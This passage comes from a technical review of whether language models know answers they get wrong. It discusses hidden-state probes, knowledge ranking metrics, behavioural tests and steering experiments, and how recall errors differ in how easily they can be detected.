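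h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(z_know − z_pred),

where the columns of W are the prediction probe's coefficients for each option. Because the edit stays within the directions that the prediction probe reads, it leaves the rest of the hidden state as it was. The later layers then process h′ in place of h. In the experiments, the researchers multiplied the knowledge probe's scores by 30 when they edited one layer, and by 10 when they edited three or six.

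Edits at six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to its probe's 76.3%, and Qwen's from 58.8% to 64.1%, far below its probe's 80.1%. On MMLU STEM, the best version raised Qwen's accuracy from 65.2% to 65.6%, and every version slightly lowered Llama's. Six-layer edits also lowered Llama's accuracy by 3.5 points on MMLU Social Sciences, where the probe provided no useful information.

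The later layers can therefore use the probe's prediction when the edit makes it strong enough. But the edit would pass on a prediction based on answer style just as well as one based on facts, so a higher score does not establish that the model knew the answers. Gains in a different format are somewhat better evidence. KAPPA, using probes from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, raised Qwen's accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2% when the questions came without options. However, a learned preference for denying a question's premise could have contributed to this gain.

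Park and colleagues also compared the directions that the two probes use. In the later layers, these were nearly at right angles, about as far apart as random directions would be. Across eight benchmarks, the answer from Llama's probe differed from the model's more often on those with a larger angle (rank correlation 0.976). For Qwen the correlation was 0.619, which could be chance with so few benchmarks. This supports the idea that the hidden state carries separate signals for the correct option and the output, but only on benchmarks where the two signals differ.

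### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Open questions allow a finer test, because researchers can compare many possible answers to the same question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some score derived from the model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. They take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and compute

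K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

Pairing each of two correct answers to the Boardwalk question, "Oasis" and "the band Oasis", with each of three wrong ones gives six pairs. In the invented scores below, the output probability ranks "Oasis" above two wrong answers and "the band Oasis" above one, so K = 3/6 = 0.5. The probe ranks both correct answers above all three wrong ones, so K = 6/6 = 1.

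| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stone Roses | No | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Oasis | Yes | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| The Smiths | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The band Oasis | Yes | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Blur | No | 0.01 | 0.05 |

K depends on the score, so the same model can have more knowledge by one score than by another. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities and internal if it uses hidden states. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score. The full definition also averages over rewordings of the question, but they used a single wording for each fact to save computation.

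They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions all asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because such answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. For each question they collected the model's most probable answer and 1,000 random samples. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where it was missing from this set. Another language model marked every answer, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand.

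The external scores were the probability that the model produces the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe on a hidden state computed from the question and the proposed answer.

The probe had a higher average K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, as it would be if the probe ranked 70% of pairs correctly and the best external score ranked 50%. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models can still recognise, when asked, some of the correct answers they fail to produce.

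One of the real cases is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Its output probabilities ranked three of eight pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

However, the probe scored the two correct answers at only 0.465 and 0.080, so a monitor that accepted answers scoring above 0.5 would have rejected both. K compares answers to the same question, while the AUROC of an error probe compares answers to different questions. A model can therefore rank the answers to every question perfectly and still have scores that detect errors poorly.

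### Answers that a model recognises but does not produce

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to those lists, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the reference answer's output probability was also below 1%.

An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time. These answers never appeared, so the models were very unlikely to give them. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the ranking. The marking data for the spouse questions contain about 220 wrong answers per question, so a random ranking would put the correct answer first about once in 220 questions. The probe ranked the correct answer first for roughly one in six of the questions with no correct sample.

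The probe may instead have learned to favour answers worded as in the dataset, a possibility the design does not fully exclude. The probe's positive training examples were top-ranked answers that matched the dataset's wording exactly, while its negative examples were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual outputs more likely. The added answers all used the dataset's wording. This would not easily explain the Volvo case, where "BMW" is as cleanly worded as "Volvo".

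A model can fail to produce an answer it would recognise because the two tasks start from different inputs. To produce "Volvo Buses", the model has to give the first word a high enough probability from the question alone, and here most of the probability went to BMW. Once the answer is in the input, the model can also process the words "Volvo Buses" and retrieve what its weights link to them, which may include the B58. In the terms used here, the knowledge was inaccessible from the question and became readable when the answer appeared.

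A multiple-choice question always lists the correct answer, so the model can already use this kind of hidden knowledge when it picks an option, which leaves fewer errors for a probe to correct. The 40% gap on open questions therefore does not carry over to multiple choice. The tiny gains on most of Park and colleagues' knowledge benchmarks would be expected if the model had already picked the correct option where it could recognise it, so that most of the remaining errors concerned facts it could not recognise.

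The two studies use different hidden states, however. Gekhman and colleagues compute a separate hidden state for each proposed answer, while Park and colleagues use a single hidden state, which has to contain the result of comparing all four options. A closer match to the first method would be to append each option of an MMLU question separately to the question and rank the four scores. If, on questions that the model answered wrongly, this method ranked the correct option first more often than the 25% expected from a random ranking, then the model would have knowledge that Park and colleagues' probe did not detect.

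### A verdict that reaches the output and gets lost there

A model can answer wrongly even when its output probabilities contain the correct answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a set of premises and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. The test had 1,200 trials, half with valid conclusions and half with conclusions made false by one change of meaning. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even though the probe was always tested on a logical structure absent from the probe's training data.

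Most of this information was also in the output. The difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. But the average difference was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the lowest values gave a "yes". Subtracting one constant, fitted on other logical structures, raised the accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%, mainly by shifting the differences towards zero.

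The probe's 0.964 came only partly from checking the logic. A probe given only the proposed conclusion, without the premises, still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the matching probe with premises. Nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows without seeing the premises, so this probe must have relied on how plausible the sentence was. It scored highest on negated conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.933. When the false conclusion used the same words with their roles swapped, the score was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. The model therefore did infer something from the premises, but less than the 0.964 suggests.

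The researchers also ran the direct test on errors with a larger model of 4 billion parameters. The model got 82 of the 1,200 trials wrong, and a probe gave the right verdict on 52 of those (63.4%). The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, against 93.2% for the model, so it also got about 30 trials wrong that the model had got right.

For comparison, they built a task in which the model had little hidden knowledge of the answer. The prompt describes an ant's moves on a grid, and the model judges a claim about where the ant ends up. Each false position is the true end point of another path, so the claim alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. With four to six moves, the 0.6B model again always answered "yes", and a probe reached only 0.581. With two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 and the logits 0.587. A probe should therefore score near 0.5 when the model has not computed the answer.

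None of these tasks requires factual recall, since the prompt contains everything needed. They matter for factual exams because a similar offset could make a model appear to fail to use knowledge it has. Such an offset might partly explain Llama's tendency not to choose "undetermined" on BBQ. It might also explain the results on true-or-false claims in Liu and colleagues' study, since GPT-J's outputs were right only 50.4% of the time and the study used only one prompt.

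But an offset cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues. If a model's bias toward calling proposed answers correct adds the same amount to every answer's score, the ranking does not change, and neither does K. Their probe must therefore outperform P(True) by using information that is not reflected in how the output probabilities rank the answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* argues that most of what earlier studies called hidden knowledge is already in the output, though its measurements support this for logic but not for recalled facts.

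The study also found a failure in versions of the task closer to multiple choice, where the model had to reply "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one order of the options, the 4B model's logits separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but favored the wrong letter (AUROC 0.03). If a model confused letters this way on a factual exam, an answer probe could correct the resulting errors. The high agreement on MMLU STEM suggests that this confusion was not a common cause of error there.

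### Whether the probe brings its own knowledge

A probe is trained on correct-answer labels that the model was not given. When the probe does better than the model, the extra knowledge might therefore come from those labels rather than the model. Control tasks with random labels can show whether a probe is able to memorise, but not what a probe trained on the real labels has learned.

Testing a probe on facts unrelated to its training questions removes the most direct form of the problem, in which the probe learns the tested answers during training. *Inside-Out*'s definition of knowledge requires a score that was not fitted to the fact being tested. Gekhman and colleagues removed every training question that also appeared in the test. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse, because a marriage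 can be asked about from either side. A linear classifier cannot learn whom a new person married from two thousand facts about other people, books and products, so it has to rely on something the model computed from the name and the proposed answer.

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions that the model answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one to the same question. They chose these questions because a probe trained on both questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong can succeed by detecting whether the model knows the topic, which is only a confidence signal. Halving the number of training questions barely changed the probe's performance.

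Unrelated facts can still share patterns. A probe might learn that large record labels are the correct answer more often than small ones, which would help it on questions about new musicians. Learning which answers are common would help little on questions about spouses, since each person is usually the answer to only one question. The gap appeared on those questions too. Shared patterns are a greater concern for TruthfulQA, where the same style of answer is correct across many unrelated questions.

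Liu and colleagues made the comparison fairer by training the model as well. They continued training GPT2-XL on question-answer pairs, then compared the fine-tuned model's outputs with a probe on the original model. The fine-tuned model was 6.9 points more accurate than the probe on science questions and 4.0 points more accurate on true-or-false claims, while the probe was 1.7 points ahead on general yes-or-no questions. Much of a probe's lead over the original model's outputs may therefore come from training on examples of the task. Those examples may have supplied the facts, or they may equally have taught the model to express what it already had.

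*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether the signal is specific to the model by training classifiers to predict whether a model's answer is correct, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. Models often fail on the same questions, so states that reflect one model's errors can also predict another's. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own states had an advantage of about 5%, but they had none in mathematics. The study tested error prediction rather than the choice of an answer, but it suggests that at least some of the factual signal is specific to the model.

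The objection does not apply to MMLU STEM, where the knowledge probe gained almost nothing. If anything, that result supports the reply to the objection, because a linear probe trained on thousands of labelled questions did not answer new ones noticeably better than the model did.

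## Behavioural tests of whether a model knows an answer it got wrong

Training an answer probe requires a model's hidden states, which outsiders cannot get for most of the strongest commercial models. Behavioural tests need only the model's outputs. For example, after a model wrongly picks The Stone Roses, researchers ask about the Boardwalk in another way and see whether it gives the correct answer, Oasis.

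If a model that got a question wrong gives the right answer when tested another way, and luck is an unlikely explanation, the model probably has the fact. If it doesn't, that test failed to bring the fact out, and another might succeed.

Researchers can correct for luck over a set of wrong answers. Suppose that for a share k of them the model has the fact and passes the test, and that it passes on the others by luck with probability c. The share that passes is f = k + (1 − k)c, and therefore

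k = (f − c) / (1 − c).

### Sampling more answers

The easiest test is to sample more answers to the same question. A lenient rule counts the fact as known if any of five further answers is correct. With four options, blind guessing passes that test about 76% of the time. If 85 of 100 questions the model got wrong passed, correcting for guessing would put the share of known facts at only (0.85 − 0.763)/(1 − 0.763), or 37%. That estimate would be nearly useless, because with 100 questions its 95% interval runs from about 7% to 66%.

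Calderon and colleagues use a stricter rule. They draw eight answers and require more than half of the gradable ones to be correct. A model guessing blindly among four options gets at least five out of eight right only 2.7% of the time. But a model with enough partial knowledge to rule out two options passes 36% of the time by guessing between the other two.

These calculations assume each answer is an independent guess, but a model that favours the letter C will choose it repeatedly. Calderon and colleagues therefore shuffle the options so that the correct one appears in each position twice, which means a model that always answers C gets two out of eight right and fails.

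The strict rule requires a change of this kind to the prompt. If C was the model's most probable answer, B had less than half of the probability, so B could make up a majority of samples from the same prompt only by chance. When the answer is a single letter, researchers who can see the letter probabilities learn nothing more from sampling, because the samples only estimate those probabilities.

A model may know the correct answer even if it never gives it in a handful of samples. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* calculates that five samples all miss a correct answer 77% of the time if its probability is 5%, and 44% of the time if its probability is 15%. Drawing many more samples is a safe remedy on open-ended questions, where guesses rarely succeed, but some correct answers that a probe ranks first never appear in 1,000 attempts.

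### Rewording the question

Rewording a question may bring out knowledge that the original wording did not. Consistent success across several wordings is good evidence that the weights store the fact, but a single success could easily be luck. Random guessing on four rewordings of a four-option question gets at least one right 68% of the time, but all four right only 0.4% of the time.

Calderon and colleagues tested the effect of wording with WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked about each fact once in words close to the source and once in conversational language. None of the 104 comparisons across 13 models showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. But the comparisons were between overall success rates, so a model could still have answered some questions correctly only in the source's wording and others only in conversational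 language.

Reversing the question made more difference than paraphrasing it. When GPT-5 had to answer without reasoning first, it correctly answered 82.9% of questions that followed the order of the source text and 74% of those that reversed it, counting only facts it had reproduced in their original context. So a reversed question, such as where Oasis played their first gig, is a more useful second question than a paraphrase of the first.

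Text placed before a question can also affect whether a model answers it correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly every time, both in its most probable answer and in random samples. They then put a short passage before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students are preparing for a test. They tested models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and kept the questions that each model now got wrong.

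Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain these errors, since the model could answer the plain question. Simhi and colleagues tested whether the model was at least unsure of its wrong answers. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a balanced sample. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the certain side of the threshold, depending on the model and the measure. For the basic Mistral model with the child's message, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9.

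A monitor that relied on confidence would miss these errors even though the model has the fact. But the Alice and Bob passage is a doubtful way to find them. In it, Alice is the smarter of the two, but Bob gives the answers and only needs to pass. Some errors may therefore come from the model imitating a mediocre student, a problem the child's message does not have.

The two passages also show that researchers using different prompts would label many facts differently. Simhi and colleagues compared the errors in the two settings using the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of errors found in both by the number found in either, and got values from 30% to 50%. If both sets were the same size, only 46% to 67% of the errors in one setting would recur in the other.

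Confident errors overlapped across prompts more than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by probability, the sets of confident errors had a similarity of 27%, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. So some confident errors depend on the question and not only on the prompt, though most did not recur.

### Reordering and removing the options

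Reordering the options shows whether the model prefers a letter or a band. Suppose it picked C, The Stone Roses, when the correct answer, Oasis, was at B. Researchers then repeat the question with Oasis at C, D and A. A model that always answers C will be right once, while one that always picks The Stone Roses will never be right. If the model chooses Oasis all three times, which random guessing would do only 1.6% of the time, the original order probably caused the error. In that case the knowledge was, in this report's terms, unused, or at least inaccessible only in that order.

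Removing the options makes lucky guesses a minor concern, because an answer such as Oasis is hard to guess without them. If a model fails the multiple-choice question but names Oasis on the open version, the options or their format must have misled it. Test writers choose plausible wrong options. For example, a WikiProfile question about the bassist who co-founded the Scottish band Love and Money has the band's guitarist and drummer as wrong options.

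Failing an open question is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the answer, because recalling a name is usually harder than recognising it. On open questions, most models did worse when the question reversed the order of the source. When given four options, 9 of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the link in both directions but failed to recall it in one.

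Because the options already help with recall, inaccessible knowledge should explain fewer errors on multiple-choice tests than on open ones.

### Restoring the context in which the model met the fact

The text from which the model probably learned a fact is the strongest reminder short of giving the answer. Calderon and colleagues give a model the opening of the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, cut off just before the bassist's name, and ask it to continue. In a second version, the same text ends with a question about the bassist. The model counts as encoding the fact if it answers correctly in either version. It must respond without reasoning, so that it cannot work out the answer from other facts.

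Their stricter test of knowing the fact consists of four open questions without the article, two in each direction. The researchers asked these with and without thinking, their term for text that a model writes before its answer. The table gives the results for eight of the 13 models as percentages of the facts. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of failures in which the model had encoded the fact.

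| Model | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but never known | Neither encoded nor known | Failures with the fact encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 83% |
| Gemma3-27b | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 58% |
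| Gemma3-12b | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 48% |
| Gemma3-4b | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 34% |
| Gemma3-1b | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 13% |

In the largest models, most failures are on facts that the model can reproduce in context, and this holds for rare facts too. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it knew 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited.

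However, most error probes discussed so far ran on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a size between the 4b and 12b versions of Gemma. In the table, half to two thirds of the failures at that size concern facts that the model could not reproduce even in context. Missing knowledge is therefore a realistic cause of error in the models that researchers usually probe, though it is rare in the strongest models of this study.

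Two features of the method limit how far these shares apply to an exam. First, a model that fails even one of the four questions does not count as knowing the fact. When the larger models answered without thinking, 40% to 50% of their failures came only from the reversed questions, so in those cases they could answer the direct ones. Second, the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training data. A set of cybersecurity or medical questions might contain many more facts that a model never learned.

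The context tests can also miss stored facts. GPT-5-mini failed both tests on 3.2% of the facts but, after thinking, answered all four questions about each correctly. It may have worked out these answers from other facts, or the tests may have failed to detect facts it had stored.

### Asking for the underlying facts

A model may know each fact needed to answer a question but fail to combine them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tests this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists until its last detail rules one out. In one example, the description fits both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein but adds that the person did not formulate the theory of special relativity, so the correct answer is Fermi. The model also answers a separate question about that detail for each scientist.

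Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a low thinking level, chose the wrong scientist in 699 cases (23.90%). In 60.66% of those errors, it answered both underlying questions correctly. This share ranged from 36% to 80% for the other models and settings, though the highest values came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made fewer than 100 errors in each setting.

Claude erred less often when it knew the facts: on 19% of the questions for which it answered both underlying questions correctly, and on 40% of the rest. The models could usually make the comparison when the facts were in the prompt. Given full profiles of both scientists, Claude made only five errors, and six of the eight combinations of model and setting produced none. But the models often did not use the facts when they had to recall them during the choice.

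The figure of 60.66% is not corrected for luck. In 38.05% of its errors, Claude got exactly one underlying question right, and in 1.29% it got neither right. If Claude had an even chance of guessing the answer whenever it lacked a fact, then for nearly every error with one right answer, there would be another in which it guessed the missing fact correctly. The share of errors in which it knew both facts would then drop to about 24%. With a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, the share would be 48%. The finding holds in either case, but its size depends on how easy the underlying questions are to guess.

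Claude erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one (17% against 34%), so a preference for famous names does not explain the errors. The paper suggests that Claude overlooks the detail that rules a person out because it strongly associates that person with a particular award, field or institution. The paper gives no direct evidence of this mechanism.

A single-fact question like the one about the Boardwalk can't be split in this way, but researchers can ask a separate yes-or-no question about each option, such as whether Oasis played their first gig there. A model guessing at random would get all four right one time in 16. Four correct answers after a wrong choice therefore suggest that the model knew the fact but failed to use it when comparing the options. Mixed results provide little evidence, since a model that answers no every time gets three out of four.

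### Letting the model reason first

Reasoning takes more computation than the other tests but often recovers the most correct answers. In the study of scientists, a high level of thinking cut Claude's errors from 699 to 182. In WikiProfile, thinking let the models trained for it recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without thinking.

It is less obvious why thinking helps with a fact that requires no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking may make answers more varied, so that a correct one appears more often. It may let the model infer the answer, for example from the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club for new bands. Or it may produce related material that helps the model recall the fact itself.

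To test the first explanation, they counted how many of the eight answers to each question were correct. Greater variety would produce more questions with one or two correct answers, but not more with seven or eight. In most models trained to think, both groups grew, which variety alone cannot explain. In the Gemma models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, the first group grew and the second shrank. When those models answer correctly after reasoning, it may be little more than the result of sampling another answer.

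To separate retrieval from inference, the researchers compared facts that a model had encoded with facts it had not. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts but only 5% to 20% of the others. This fits retrieval, because a model can't retrieve what it has not stored. The researchers acknowledge that inference could also explain the gap, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. They prefer retrieval because it is the simpler explanation for facts that consist of a single link.

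On multiple-choice questions, reasoning can also help a model use partial knowledge to rule out some options, which makes it more likely to guess correctly. A correct answer after reasoning is better evidence that the model knows the answer if the question is asked without options, or if the written reasoning includes the decisive fact.

A model that answers wrongly after reasoning may still know the fact, because more thinking does not always help. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 73 errors about scientists at its low thinking setting and 92 at its high one.

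### Whether hidden states distinguish the kinds of error

Behavioural tests can be used to check a central prediction of the missing-knowledge hypothesis, that error probes should do better where the model has the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports how well several detectors identified when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the wrong scientist, first on all questions and then only on those for which the model had shown that it knew the facts about both candidates.

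| Detector | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, facts known |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on middle-layer hidden states | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| SAPLMA (hidden states of one layer) | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| ICR Probe (changes between hidden states) | 0.569 | 0.573 |
| Three measures of disagreement among sampled answers | 0.528–0.580 | 0.518–0.593 |

The first detector improved noticeably, but the other two hidden-state detectors barely improved. Leaving out unknown facts would have raised scores somewhat just by removing many lucky guesses, which are common with two options. Even when Llama knew the facts, no detector exceeded 0.73, so missing knowledge can't be the main reason for the weak results on these questions.

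Faulty labels can't be the cause either. A separate checker that read the profiles of both scientists after Llama had answered reached 0.987 on all questions, so the errors were easy to recognise given the facts. Llama may still not have retrieved those facts while it was choosing, which would leave nothing in its hidden states for a probe to detect. That would be evidence against the explanation that Llama lacked the knowledge, but not against the explanation that it couldn't access it.

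*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* sorts errors into finer categories, using 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of open questions about entities of varying popularity. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B each gave their most probable answer and five samples, and could reply "I don't know". They gave that reply on 57% to 78% of the questions. Missing knowledge evidently does lower a model's confidence in many cases, contrary to what the hypothesis requires. A multiple-choice test usually hides this because the model has to answer with a letter.

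The researchers divided most of the remaining wrong answers into three groups:

- In reachable errors, at least one of the five samples was correct (71 questions for Llama, 33 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma).
- In uncertain errors, no sample was correct and at most two repeated the wrong answer (180, 123 and 328 questions).
- In confident errors, no sample was correct and at least four repeated the wrong answer (259, 83 and 576 questions).

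They trained a probe to predict, from the hidden state just before the answer, whether any of the six answers would be correct. They compared it with the entropy of the first answer token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Among wrong answers, the probe separated reachable errors from the others better than entropy did in Llama and Gemma. It also flagged uncertain errors more often than confident ones, by 21 to 32 percentage points, but it was no better than entropy at telling these two apart in any of the models.

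The same study then tried to turn errors into abstentions by steering, or adding a fixed vector to the hidden state while the model runs. The vector pointed from the average state for questions with a correct answer among the six to the average for questions without one. Because the model answered "I don't know" to most questions without a correct answer, the vector mainly represents the difference between answering correctly and abstaining.

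| Change after steering toward "unknown" | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors that became abstentions | +44 points | +30 points | +18 points |
| The same with a random vector | +7 points | +9 points | +1 point |
| Confident errors that became abstentions | +5 points | +4 points | +2 points |
| Correct answers that became abstentions | +7 points | +3 points | +1 point |

When pushed, the model held to its confident errors about as firmly as to its correct answers. In this respect, it treats an answer it repeats without apparent grounds much like one it knows. The hypothesis requires this similarity to explain why error probes would miss such answers. Llama and Gemma also made more confident errors than uncertain ones.

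Steering rarely corrected the models' errors. Among reachable errors, 11%, 3% and 3% became correct in the three models, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% with a random vector. The researchers interpret these corrections as cases where the answers were nearly tied and any small perturbation could change the choice, rather than as retrieval of a fact.

More encouragingly, in the study that distinguishes first-order from second-order systems, Kumaran and colleagues report an internal signal that predicts which of a model's errors it can correct. Such a signal is more relevant to verification than a confidence signal is.

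### Sorting 100 wrong answers

In an invented example, a model has given 100 wrong answers to four-option questions about single facts. Researchers apply four tests in turn, each covering only the answers that failed the earlier tests.

First they repeat the question eight times with the options shuffled and require at least five correct answers. Next they remove the options, ask in both directions, and require a majority of eight answers to be correct in at least one direction. Then they ask for a verdict on each option separately and require all four verdicts to be right. Finally they restore the options, let the model reason, and again require at least five correct answers out of eight.

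| Test | Answers tested | Passed | Chance of a lucky pass | Expected lucky passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled options | 100 | 15 | 2.7% | 2.4 |
| No options, both directions | 85 | 20 | About 0 | 0 |
| Verdict on each option | 65 | 11 | 6.25% | 3.6 |
| Reasoning first | 54 | 9 | 2.7% | 1.3 |

In total, 55 answers pass a test, about seven of them by luck. The researchers can therefore conclude that the model knows the answers to roughly 48 of the questions it got wrong. For the other 52 or so, they have no evidence that it knows the answer. If the model had often narrowed its choice to two options, more of the passes would be due to luck and the estimate would be lower than 48.

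The 15 answers that pass the first test probably went wrong because of the original order of the options or the model's preference for a letter. The 20 that pass the second may have gone wrong because of the wording, the direction of the question or a plausible wrong option. For these and the later groups, we would need an answer probe on the original question to tell whether the model couldn't access the knowledge or didn't use it.

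The model may lack the knowledge needed for the 45 answers that fail every test. On some of these questions it scatters its choices, and on others it keeps choosing the same wrong band. Restoring the original context, as Calderon and colleagues do, might still recover some of the facts.

If the model guesses blindly on the 52 facts for which it has shown no knowledge, it will pick the correct letter at least once in five further answers for about 40 of them. Under the lenient sampling rule, the researchers would have counted those facts as known.

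To test the hypothesis on this exam, researchers would also have to run the same tests on the questions the model answered correctly, because some of those answers are lucky guesses. They could then compute the error probe's AUROC separately for the questions whose answers the model knows and for the rest.

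## Studies of how a model processes facts it recalls, confuses or lacks

Behavioural tests sort a model's errors by what it can answer under other conditions. Other studies examine how the model arrives at an error, and they have produced the main alternative to the missing-knowledge hypothesis, which is that a model can reach a wrong answer through the same recall process that gives it right ones. For example, it might link the Boardwalk with Manchester bands and rank The Stone Roses highest. The hidden state would then look much as it does for a well-founded answer, so an error probe would have little to detect, whether or not the model also has the fact about Oasis.

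### Errors that come from recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this view on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They gave each model 12,293 sentences, such as "The name of the father of [person] is", to complete with a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama completed 3,506 correctly.

They divided the errors into two kinds. An associated error draws on something the model has learned about the person. In their example, a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together. An unassociated error has no such basis, as when a model gives Portland as the birthplace of a Brenda Johnston it has learned nothing about.

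To label each error, they used attention, the operation by which a layer brings information from earlier tokens to a later one. They blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. If p is a token's original probability, q its probability after blocking, and m the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

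summed over all tokens. It is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of probabilities have no token in common. An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for the model's correct answers. By this rule Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. For Mistral the share was 14%.

The threshold, the average for correct answers, is strict. Many correct answers must fall below it, so some "unassociated" errors probably rely on the name as much as an ordinary correct answer does.

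Cheang and colleagues then traced the computation through three steps that earlier work had found in correct recall. First, early layers gather what the model has learned about the person at the tokens of the name. Attention in the middle layers then carries this information to the last token, and the upper layers extract the requested item.

| Step | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
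| Length of the hidden-state vectors at the name | About the same as for correct answers | About 5% shorter in layers 10 to 15 |
| Information carried from the name to the last token | As strong as for correct answers | Weaker |
| Similarity among last-token hidden states at layer 25 (cosine) | About 0.2, as for correct answers | About 0.5 |

The last row compares hidden states within each group. In the early layers they all point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, because the sentences share a template. Information about each person then makes them less similar. This change is smaller for unassociated errors, where little of that information reaches them.

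The evidence in the middle row is partly circular, because the labels came from blocking the same attention. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their results at the name and at the last token as independent support. Corrupting the hidden states in those two places changed correct answers and associated errors a lot, and unassociated errors much less.

The mix of errors also varied with how well known the person was. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of completions were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most viewed people, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so nearly three in ten errors about them were associated.

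### Detection scores for each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues trained a separate detector to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers per detector. They also scored signals that don't require access to hidden states. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
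| Hidden states at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

For Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.63 and 0.92.

These results contradict the simplest form of the missing-knowledge hypothesis. Errors are easiest to detect for the people the model has the least knowledge about, because this lack shows in the hidden state and in the answer's probability. But a detector can find these errors without checking the answer. Page views alone, which don't depend on the answer, predict errors almost as well as the hidden states at the person's name.

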